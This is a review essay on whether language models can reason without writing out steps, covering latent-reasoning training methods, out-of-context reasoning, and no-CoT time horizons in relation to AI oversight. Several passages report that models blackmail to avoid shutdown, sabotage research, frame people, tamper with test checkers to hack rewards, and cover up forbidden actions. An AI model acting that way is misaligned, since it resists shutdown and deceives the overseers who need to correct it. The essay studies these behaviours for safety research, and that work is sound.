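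Two further pairs of models separate the effect of training on written solutions from the effect of extra computation. A model with meaningless pause tokens before its answer scored 16.4% when trained on answers alone and 24.1% when the pauses gradually replaced written steps during training. A model with no extra tokens scored 16.5% when trained on answers alone and 21.6% when written steps were gradually removed during training. Both models in each pair use the same amount of computation at test time, so the gains of five to eight points must come from training on the solutions. These gains are perhaps the clearest evidence from these experiments that a network can retain something it learned from written steps after they are removed.

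Continuous thoughts added about another ten points on GSM8K under the same schedule. But GPT-2 scored 30% without them when trained with Deng and colleagues' more careful deletion schedule, which narrows the advantage of continuous thoughts to about four points.

Removing the written steps helped on ProsQA, a logic test that Hao and colleagues created, in which the model has to find a chain of statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus" among many distracting ones. GPT-2 scored 76.7% after training on answers alone and 77.5% with written steps, but 97% with Coconut. The researchers explain that a model that writes its steps often commits to a wrong branch early, whereas continuous thoughts can keep several branches open. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model with no extra tokens reached 95.5% on the same training schedule. Here the written solutions were useful for training,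 even though writing them at test time hardly helped.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) dropped the stages in *CODI* because they suspected that models forget what they learned in earlier ones. Instead, one network learns two tasks at once. As the teacher, it reads the question and a correct written solution and learns to produce the text. As the student, it replaces the solution with six continuous thoughts. Training also pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". By that point, the teacher's hidden states reflect the written solution, so matching them trains the student's thoughts to have the same effect. The loss for this matching is the average absolute difference between the two sets of states across all layers.

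On GSM8K, the resulting model nearly matched the accuracy of written reasoning when built on GPT-2 and came fairly close when built on Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. The table compares the results.

| Method | Model | Answers alone | Steps removed | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied hidden states | GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 41% |
| Copied hidden states | GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 22% | 44% |
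| Stepwise internalisation | GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Stepwise internalisation | GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Stepwise internalisation | Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Stepwise internalisation | Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |
| Coconut | GPT-2 | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% |
| CODI | GPT-2 Small | 19.1% | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| CODI | Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |

By this measure, CODI recovers 98% of the benefit of written steps in GPT-2 and 80% in Llama, while stepwise internalisation recovers 43% in Mistral. But the methods test different abilities. CODI and Coconut still run one pass after another before answering, without writing the steps out. A model trained by stepwise internalisation has no passes between the question and the answer. Its results are therefore better evidence of what an ordinary model, or a reward model that outputs a score from a single pass, could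 do.

### Newer methods, still at small scale

Researchers still disagree about how closely silent steps should follow written ones. Coconut supervises only the answer and CODI supervises the reasoning as a whole, so *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds supervision for every silent step. It reports that this makes training more stable. *LoRi* (2026) matches the steps more loosely. It treats the teacher's hidden states as a path that varies mainly in a few directions, and trains the student to follow those directions without reproducing each step.

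All these methods imitate written solutions. The leading models that reason in writing moved beyond imitation through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the successful ones. This is difficult with continuous thoughts because the usual algorithms need the probability of each step, which a hidden state doesn't have. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) randomly switched off parts of the network to produce varied thoughts, used that variation to estimate each thought's probability, and reinforced the sequences that led to correct answers. It also trained the model to decide when to stop, with a limit of 12 thoughts.

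Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single attempts only slightly. CODI with Llama 3.2 1B went from 55.22% to 55.27% on GSM8K, and Coconut with GPT-2 went from 34.1% to 35.6%. It helped more when the model had several attempts. For example, the share of GSM8K problems that Coconut with Llama solved at least once in eight tries rose from 24.6% to 30.5%.

You et al. report that their improved CODI model, which reasons without writing out its steps, beats written reasoning by about one point on GSM8K. They use a score of 54.1% for written reasoning, but Shen et al. measured 61.6% for the same base model. Shen et al. also list 54.1%, but for a version trained on wordier solutions. The improved CODI model is still about six points below the 61.6% score.

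Work since 2025 has narrowed the gap with written reasoning, but mostly in models of about a billion parameters or fewer and on problems with short solutions. The usual training solutions for GSM8K, for example, contain only equations and are about 20 tokens long. On harder problems, You and colleagues tested a related technique that feeds weighted blends of words back into the model. A three-billion-parameter model using this technique solved 3.3% of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 0.5% for the same model using ordinary written reasoning. Scores from such a small model are weak evidence of what a leading model could internalise.

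### Cases where the training does harm

Removing the written steps can leave a model less accurate than if it had never seen them. When Shen and colleagues applied stepwise internalisation to Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 19% on GSM8K, while the same model trained on answers alone scored 30.9%. It also did worse than the answer-only model on three other sets of word problems, by 32 points on one. GPT-2 Small dropped to 3.2% when the solutions were in full sentences instead of bare equations, compared with 19.1% for answers alone. Coconut also did poorly on Llama, scoring 21.2% in tests by You and colleagues. The gain with Mistral 7B shows that stepwise internalisation can work in a larger model, but these failures suggest that it doesn't work reliably.

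A silent model may also learn a shortcut. Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the teacher's solutions to guard against this. Otherwise the teacher could have copied its answer from that step, and its hidden states at the colon would have held the result without much of the reasoning. They also tested the models on a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers, to see how well the method carried over to new problems. GPT-2's accuracy fell to 9.9% when trained with CODI and to 9.8% when trained to write its steps, so the silent model was no more dependent on familiar numbers. With Llama, the silent model did somewhat worse, scoring 12.8% compared with 15.6% for the model that wrote its steps.

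Training on rationales can lower accuracy even when researchers don't remove them. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with rationales before the answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to correct answers. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. They helped most on harder tasks. The researchers found the same pattern of gains and losses with other models, prompts and training settings.

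The model in this experiment still wrote a rationale before each answer at test time, so the harm could have come from learning the rationales or from having to write them. The results of Hsieh and colleagues suggest that writing them caused at least part of the harm. On common-sense questions, T5 lost about a point when it had to write a rationale first, and gained about a point when it learned the same kind of rationales as a side task and then answered directly. Similarly, on ProsQA, GPT-2 did far better after learning from written solutions and then dropping them. A poor explanation can lead a model to a wrong answer if the model has to build on it, so training on reasoning may still help on a task where written reasoning hurts.

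### Non-thinking modes that write their reasoning anyway

All the removal experiments above control what the model may write before it answers. Many newer models instead have a setting that supposedly turns reasoning off. Better results in that setting can easily be mistaken for internalised reasoning.

The Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, have two modes that share the same weights. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of thought inside a marked block before giving its answer. In non-thinking mode, the prompt already contains an empty, closed block, so the model moves straight to its response, but it still reasons in writing there. On problems from the AIME competition, the eight-billion-parameter version wrote about 2,700 tokens per response in non-thinking mode before any further training. By comparison, GPT-2 wrote about two tokens on GSM8K after stepwise internalisation.

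Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models only in non-thinking mode, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The largest model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its responses grew to about 7,200 tokens, and expressions of second thoughts, such as "wait", became ten times as frequent. The model had begun to reason in its answer as it used to in the thinking block, which the researchers call thinking leakage.

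The gain might have come from a new skill rather than from longer responses, so Zhu and colleagues looked for its cause inside the largest model. At each layer, they found eight directions in the hidden states that distinguish thinking from non-thinking mode in the original model. While the trained model was generating, they reset its hidden states along those directions to the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9%, so the reset removed three quarters of the gain. Responses shrank from about 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Resetting eight random directions removed none of the gain, and resetting the eight directions in which the hidden states vary most removed 22%. Each score is based on only 180 responses, but the difference between the interventions is large.

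In another test, the researchers amplified the changes that training had made to the weights. Accuracy peaked at 72%, below the original model's 74% in thinking mode. At the strongest setting they describe, about half the responses contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although the model had not opened one.

The reward depended only on the final answer, not on the length of the reasoning. But when the original model answered the same question several times, its correct responses tended to resemble thinking mode slightly more than its wrong ones did, so rewarding correct answers favoured that style. The same could happen in any training that rewards correct answers without limiting how much the model writes. Evidence that a model has internalised its reasoning should therefore include a count of the tokens it wrote before answering, whatever the mode is called.

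## Training experiments on whether facts and reasons guide later behaviour

Besides procedures, training texts contain facts and reasons for acting one way rather than another, and a model might act on these later without mentioning them. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Taken out of context* as out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. They were concerned that a model whose training data described a safety test might recognise the test and give the answers that pass it, even if the prompt didn't mention a test.

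### Acting on a description

The main experiment used seven invented chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin replies in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2020, on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of these chatbots' replies. They then named a chatbot in the prompt, asked a question, and checked whether GPT-3 answered as that chatbot would. GPT-3 had to answer without writing any reasoning.

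GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time when its training data repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times. It had scored 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. Accuracy rose to 17% when the data contained 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Adding examples of three other chatbots performing their tasks didn't help unless the data also included paraphrases.

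Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions in response to new prompts, so poor memory does not explain the low scores. Acting on the descriptions was harder and improved more with model size. Paraphrasing may help partly because it can present the same fact in several word orders. The researchers found that training a model on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not make it more likely to give his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called".

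In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot. Some training documents stated that the company, Latent, released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin replies in German, so the model had to combine the two facts. The best model scored 9%. But with one prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the questions. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this.

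### Inferring a fact that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) removed the description as well. They trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between known cities and five cities identified only by number. City 50337, for example, was Paris, and one statement gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. No single statement was enough to identify the city. They also left out known cities within 2,000 km of the numbered ones, so that the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour.

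The researchers then asked the model which city City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. The answer was right 56% of the time on average across the five places and ten trained models. When the question was about local food and the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right option a probability of 57%.

Other tasks required more evidence or a more abstract conclusion. A model needed at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. The models' stated probabilities were not very accurate, but the researchers could still use them to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 trained GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. After training only on inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could often write the definition of a simple function, such as x + 14, but it struggled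 with more complex ones.

To test when the model worked out that City 50337 was Paris, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training statements directly into the prompt and again allowed no written reasoning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities and the coins. If a model can't infer the city from statements in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling them during a single forward pass. The researchers conclude that the model probably learned the hidden fact during training.

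This makes "reasoning" a slightly too strong word for what the model does when it answers. Training may have adjusted the weights until "City 50337" worked much like another name for Paris. If so, naming the local food in City 50337 takes about as much computation as naming the local food in Paris.

### Joining two new facts

Models did much worse when Balesni and colleagues asked where Russ's spouse was born, a question built from two invented facts. Without written steps, all four models, including GPT-4o, scored at chance. They also showed no sign of partial knowledge, since throughout training they assigned correct answers about the same probability as answers taken at random from the test set.

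The main difference seems to be how many of the facts are new. The food question combines one new fact, that City 50337 is Paris, with facts about Paris that the model learned in pretraining. The question about Russ combines two new facts. Balesni and colleagues' models often succeeded when only one of the two facts was invented.

Results from the other two projects fit this explanation. Treutlein and colleagues asked models to apply one newly learned function to the output of another. Accuracy was only six percentage points above the baseline, even though the training data included such combinations of other functions. Models also scored lower on the version of the chatbot test that required two new facts than on the one that required a single fact.

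The order of layers may explain this. To answer the question about Russ, a network must first identify the spouse, Hay, and then look up Hay's birthplace. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) notes that standard transformers typically retrieve facts in their shallow layers. By the time the network has identified Hay, the computation may already have passed the layers that store Hay's birthplace. Pretraining may store a familiar fact in several layers, including later ones, because the fact appears in so many contexts. This would explain why old facts are easier to add, but it is a conjecture.

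Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found that transformers learned to combine facts without writing out the steps only through grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and begins to generalise only after much more training on them. The networks could then answer combined questions they had not seen, but only if the facts involved had appeared in other combined questions during training, and not just in isolation.

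The same networks did succeed with isolated facts when the task was to compare them, such as deciding which of two people is older. Wang and colleagues link this difference to how the network's learned circuit is arranged. A network can look up two ages at the same time in the same layers, while a question about a spouse's birthplace needs one lookup after the other. Wang and colleagues suggest designs that share knowledge between layers.

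*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* tested such a design, a transformer whose layers share weights, much like a looped transformer. Earlier work had shown that these networks can learn to combine facts in ways they have not seen. But in the new experiments, this ability did not carry over to newly added facts as the researchers had expected. On familiar types of question, a network followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking. The long training mainly connected memorised facts to that path, so learning to combine one set of facts doesn't guarantee that a network can combine another.

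These results don't rule out silent reasoning in large current models, which combine facts learned in pretraining much better than 2024 models did. But they suggest that training on a few new documents is a poor way to teach a model something it must combine with other new information.

### Training on the reasons for good conduct

Developers also want models to learn why some actions are better than others. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets out the values the company wants them to have and the reasons for those values (*Claude's New Constitution*). In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such reasons changes what a model does.

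The tests put the model in a fictional dilemma where an unethical act would help it reach its goal. In one, the model is about to be shut down and has emails revealing an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, acted unethically in 22% of cases on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved properly. This had surprisingly little effect, reducing the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with an added instruction, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instruction before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more. Training on the best set of these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

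In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant explains what could go wrong and leaves the choice of threshold to the people responsible for the grid. This dataset worked as well as one about 28 times its size, although it contained no cases in which the AI itself faced temptation.

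| Training data | Size in tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Proper conduct in test-like dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

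The last row comes from a test of how the researchers made the advice data. In the final step, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that rewrite, the advice data made little difference. The quality of the responses therefore mattered a great deal, and discussing ethical problems was not enough on its own.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence for this, because the assistant behaved properly in both datasets, and some comparisons gave similar results when the datasets were the same size. But the less effective responses also contained reasons. In one they quote, the assistant rejects sabotage because it would compromise its integrity. So the experiment compares brief ethical reasoning with fuller reasoning, and the added instructions may also have changed the tone and the values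 expressed.

A much larger experiment resembles the one with Pangolin. Researchers trained a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. After some ordinary chat training, the model resorted to blackmail in 19% of cases, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents. The stories were not about blackmail, and many showed only difficult conversations with users. In related runs, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic had earlier used similar documents to give a model a hidden objective for auditors to find.

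Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which the researchers take as a sign that these models had partly internalised it. However, the models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later and stronger model, did this. As with the chatbots, a model can learn a description without adopting it as fully.

These results are not evidence that the models reasoned silently, because the models wrote out their reasoning when tested. In a typical blackmailing response from before training on the advice data, the model argued that shutdown would end its ability to serve its goal. In a quoted response from after the training, the model listed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision. The training examples had the separate thinking mode turned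 off, but their visible replies contained explanations. So the models learned from written reasons and then wrote similar reasons before they acted.

### Clean answers with suspect reasoning

In context distillation, a model generates responses under an instruction and is then trained on those responses with the instruction removed. This teaches the model to behave as though the instruction were still there.

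OpenAI used a version of this in deliberative alignment, a training method it introduced in 2024 for models that reason in writing. A model first answers requests with a safety policy in its prompt and discusses the relevant rules in its chain of thought. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning and answers. Next, they train it with reinforcement learning, using a grader that is given the policy. The finished model can recall rules that are not in its prompt, but it works out in writing how they apply before it answers. In the chatbot experiments, models recalled a description easily but had difficulty acting on it, and here the chain of thought handles that harder step. The model's good conduct therefore doesn't show that it could apply the rules without writing out its reasoning.

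Context distillation can also teach bad habits. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) describes an example involving reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Its programming problems included an incorrect test. For example, a test for a function that adds two numbers might expect 2 + 2 to give 5. A correct function returns 4 and fails that test. A hack passes it by adding a special rule that returns 5 for those inputs.

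The researchers generated solutions with a prompt that encouraged hacking, discarded the hacks, and trained the model on the honest solutions without that prompt. The dataset had only 146 examples, so they checked many by hand and removed two or three hacks that an automated judge had missed. Although every remaining answer was honest, the model hacked more often after training, even on problems like those in the dataset.

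The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the answers. According to figures the researchers added to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Most did not look very suspicious. In a sample of ten, one researcher judged seven innocent, one borderline and two as suspicious as the post's worst examples.

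This is a useful counterpart to the Claude results, because training on honest answers made behaviour worse when the reasoning behind them was poor. But it isn't a clean test of silent reasoning either, because the model had learned to write that kind of reasoning before its code. The most obvious explanation is that it wrote more about passing tests and then acted on what it had written.

In later work, Azarbal and other colleagues reversed the method. They generated responses under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model to give those responses under prompts that were more tolerant of it. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on well-behaved responses reduced misconduct more when the same responses followed an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals.

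Models can also learn to hack directly from examples of hacking. Wang (2026) used Countdown-Code, a set of mathematical puzzles in which a model can either solve the problem or tamper with the program that checks its answer. Open-weight models learned to tamper when a small fraction of their training examples contained tampering. Training only on clean answers removes that cause, but the 2025 result suggests that developers need to check the reasoning too.

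### How far alignment training carries over

The Claude results would matter less if Claude had improved only in situations like those in the tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

*Teaching Claude Why* reports that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it then almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with newer methods.

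Training on reasons has evidently not solved the problem, even if it generalises better than training on refusals. Anthropic had applied the newer methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey noted in December 2026 that Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. In this study, AI agents developed training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

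But each of these methods targeted a failure that researchers could already define and measure. A model can become less deceptive on several tests without acquiring a character that guides it in situations nobody has thought to test. Chen and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict Lindsey's much.

### A learned habit or a reason applied

If a model trained on ethical explanations refuses to blackmail anyone and writes nothing before refusing, it might have silently applied what it learned about privacy and legitimate authority. Or the training might have made it generally reluctant to threaten people, which takes no reasoning at the time.

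The three tests that Kutasov and colleagues averaged can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the right choice in each is to avoid the unethical option, and a general reluctance would be enough to do that. A better test would change the facts so that the same reason supports a different action. For example, a model might learn to accept shutdown because its developer made the decision through a proper process, and researchers could then have an intruder order the shutdown. If the model accepts that order just as readily, it has probably learned a habit of compliance rather than the reason for complying.

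Berglund and colleagues came across a case in which a habit replaced the use of a fact. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model, on the chatbot descriptions, and trained a second copy on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin. They then asked each, as Pangolin, for a film review and used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

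The prompt did not mention German. The copy trained on descriptions of Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps and reached a reward of 9.16. The copy trained without them never found the bonus for German, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. The descriptions were the only difference between the two copies' training data, so they must have led the model to the bonus.

After that training, however, the model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. Its use of German no longer depended on the fact that had first led to it. A test that named only Pangolin would have missed this change, because the model would have replied in German either way.

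## How well current models answer with no written reasoning

Researchers measure a model's no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) ability by giving it problems that people solve in several steps, making it answer immediately, and counting the correct answers. A raw score depends on how hard the problems are, so researchers often convert it into a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. The longest measured horizons rose from about three and a half minutes in late 2025 to somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour in September 2026.

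### From two-step questions to a time scale

The early tests used pairs of well-known facts. In 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used prompts like the one about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", and Yang, Kassner and colleagues studied how models could use a shortcut to answer such questions correctly. In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent models could combine two or even three real facts without writing out any reasoning, as in the question about Tesla's age at death.

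These questions show whether a model can combine facts, but they only roughly measure how much reasoning it can do. A model also fails them if it doesn't know one of the facts. Mathematics problems need less specialised knowledge and take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours, so researchers can look for the problem length at which a model begins to fail.

To find the horizon, they sort the problems by how long a person would need and fit an S-shaped curve to the model's results. The curve can be written as

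P(correct on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where h is the horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If s is large, the model solves nearly everything shorter than h and almost nothing longer.

In practice the decline is gradual. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a post about a then-new OpenAI model, includes a fit with h at about 19 minutes and s at about 0.55. On that curve, the model solves 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half, 59% of ten-minute tasks, and 22% of three-hour tasks. A 19-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean the model is reliable on all shorter tasks.

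### Finding problems the model has not memorised

Greenblatt studied mathematics in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He first had trouble finding suitable problems. Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right without writing any steps on a popular set of mathematics problems and on past papers from two American high-school competitions, the AMC and the AIME. It did no worse on the harder problems, which Greenblatt took as strong evidence of memorisation, because a model working out its answers would fail more often as the problems got harder.

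Greenblatt then put together 907 easier problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, a competition for American middle schools, and most of the rest came from fairly obscure Hungarian competitions. Opus 4.5 did steadily worse on these problems as difficulty rose. He suspects that most of them were in its training data, but probably not next to their answers.

A model can also write reasoning in its reply. To prevent this, Greenblatt told the models to give only a number and showed them ten example problems with bare answers. For Claude models, he also started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to produce the number next.

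The human times are the weakest part of the method, because Greenblatt didn't time anyone. He asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME. Opus 4.5 was also the model being tested, and it may underestimate the times for problems it finds easy. Greenblatt doesn't trust its estimates below half a minute.

Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that it had rated at three to four minutes, which is where the figure of three and a half minutes comes from. One of them asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right. It got another problem at the same level wrong, which asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. (There are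 eight, from 121 to 979.)

The octopus problem also shows why memorisation is hard to rule out completely. The number of ways to pair up eight things is a standard result in combinatorics, so the model may have recognised the type of problem and recalled 105 without multiplying anything. Recognising the problem and recalling the answer would still take some reasoning, but less than a student would do in three minutes.

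### Extra tokens that contain no steps

In the same project, Greenblatt added text containing no reasoning to the prompt. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem raised Opus 4.5's score on the 907 problems from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots raised it to 50%, and 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text raised it to 51%, so the type of filler evidently made little difference.

Giving the problem five times instead of once also raised the score to 51%. Like filler, the copies give the network more positions but no more layers. They may also help by letting the model process the problem's opening words with the whole problem available, which it can't do in the first copy because it reads from left to right.

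Many models gained from neither. The table shows results on 600 arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each.

| Model | Problem given once | Problem given ten times | Filler: counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
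| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |

The changes for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4 are small enough to be chance. Reading Between the Dots, however, reported a gain from filler for DeepSeek V3, so the effect may depend on the task. The earliest model Greenblatt found to benefit measurably was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. Repeats were more reliable than filler, which seriously hurt Gemini 3 Pro's performance for reasons nobody has explained.

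Greenblatt estimates that repeating a competition problem in the prompt lengthens a capable model's horizon by a factor of about 1.3. Opus 4.5's horizon of 3.5 minutes already includes this gain, because he measured it with five copies of the problem. With one copy, it would be closer to 2.75 minutes.

Greenblatt describes the effect as a very basic form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which seems a stronger description than the results require. The network has to spread its computation over the extra positions and read the results back, but it could do this without representing its own thinking. He also notes that filler and repeats might help only with arithmetic. They raised scores on word problems too, but most word problems contain arithmetic, which may be the part the models were getting wrong.

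### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the start of September 2026. Within days, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on 37 benchmarks (sets of test problems) that already had results for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. Astra was instructed to give its final answer as the first token of its reply, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Some of the results are below.

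| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (inferring a rule from example grids) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| A-level exam questions, short answers | 69% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

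Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. It followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error, whereas the questions used in 2024 took two steps. The mathematics benchmark appears to be Greenblatt's, since it uses his first name and has 897 problems, which is his 907 minus the ten he used as examples. If so, Opus 4.5's score of 45% can be roughly compared with the scores of Astra and GPT-5.5.

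The two OpenAI models were tested slightly differently. Astra was told more forcefully to answer immediately, and it answered each question once, while GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times. The stronger instruction may explain part of the rise from 1% to 55%, but hardly all of it.

Six of the benchmarks ask for longer answers, so the ban on written reasoning restricts models less. On one of these, a set of competitive programming problems, Astra scored 79%. A program takes many tokens to write, and a model can work out the solution while writing it. The other 31 benchmarks need only a short answer, so they are better evidence of how well models answer without written reasoning.

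Astra's scores are too high to convert easily into a horizon. It got at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and it failed too few of the longer tasks to show where the fitted curve should fall. The 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a margin of error from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the set.

The researchers thought this was implausible. They added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with a margin of error from 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's success hardly varied, they got 9 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

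A reader of the post objected that the fitted curve didn't predict those failures, so the assumption must rest on other evidence. The researchers replied that the curve was not very informative when the model solved nearly everything, and that Astra already fails at some puzzles that take people only minutes, so it would presumably fail at versions that take days. This is a fair reason to assume failure, but it doesn't justify using ten imaginary benchmarks. With three imaginary benchmarks starting at two hours, the typical estimate is 39 minutes, and with twenty it is 16. The low end varied less, staying between 6 and 11 minutes whatever the researchers assumed about the missing tasks.

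GPT-5.5's horizon on nearly the same benchmarks was 3 minutes, but its margin of error ran from under a minute to about an hour, so it overlaps with Astra's. The raw scores are therefore better evidence of progress, because they don't depend on estimates of how long people take. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even their cautious figure of 9 minutes for Astra passes the 7-minute mark more than a year early.

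A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. The researchers could estimate horizons for some individual benchmarks, and these ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to more than two and a half hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions. The time people need for a task is evidently a poor guide to how much silent computation it requires. People solve KenKen and Sudoku by trying a number, seeing where it leads and taking it back if it fails. This is hard to do in a fixed number of layers, which may explain the low puzzle scores.

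### The UK institute's figures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks how well models answer without written reasoning (no-CoT ability) because silent reasoning affects how well people can oversee AI systems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

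The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports AISI's mathematics results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out its working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are, not measurements of how long students took.

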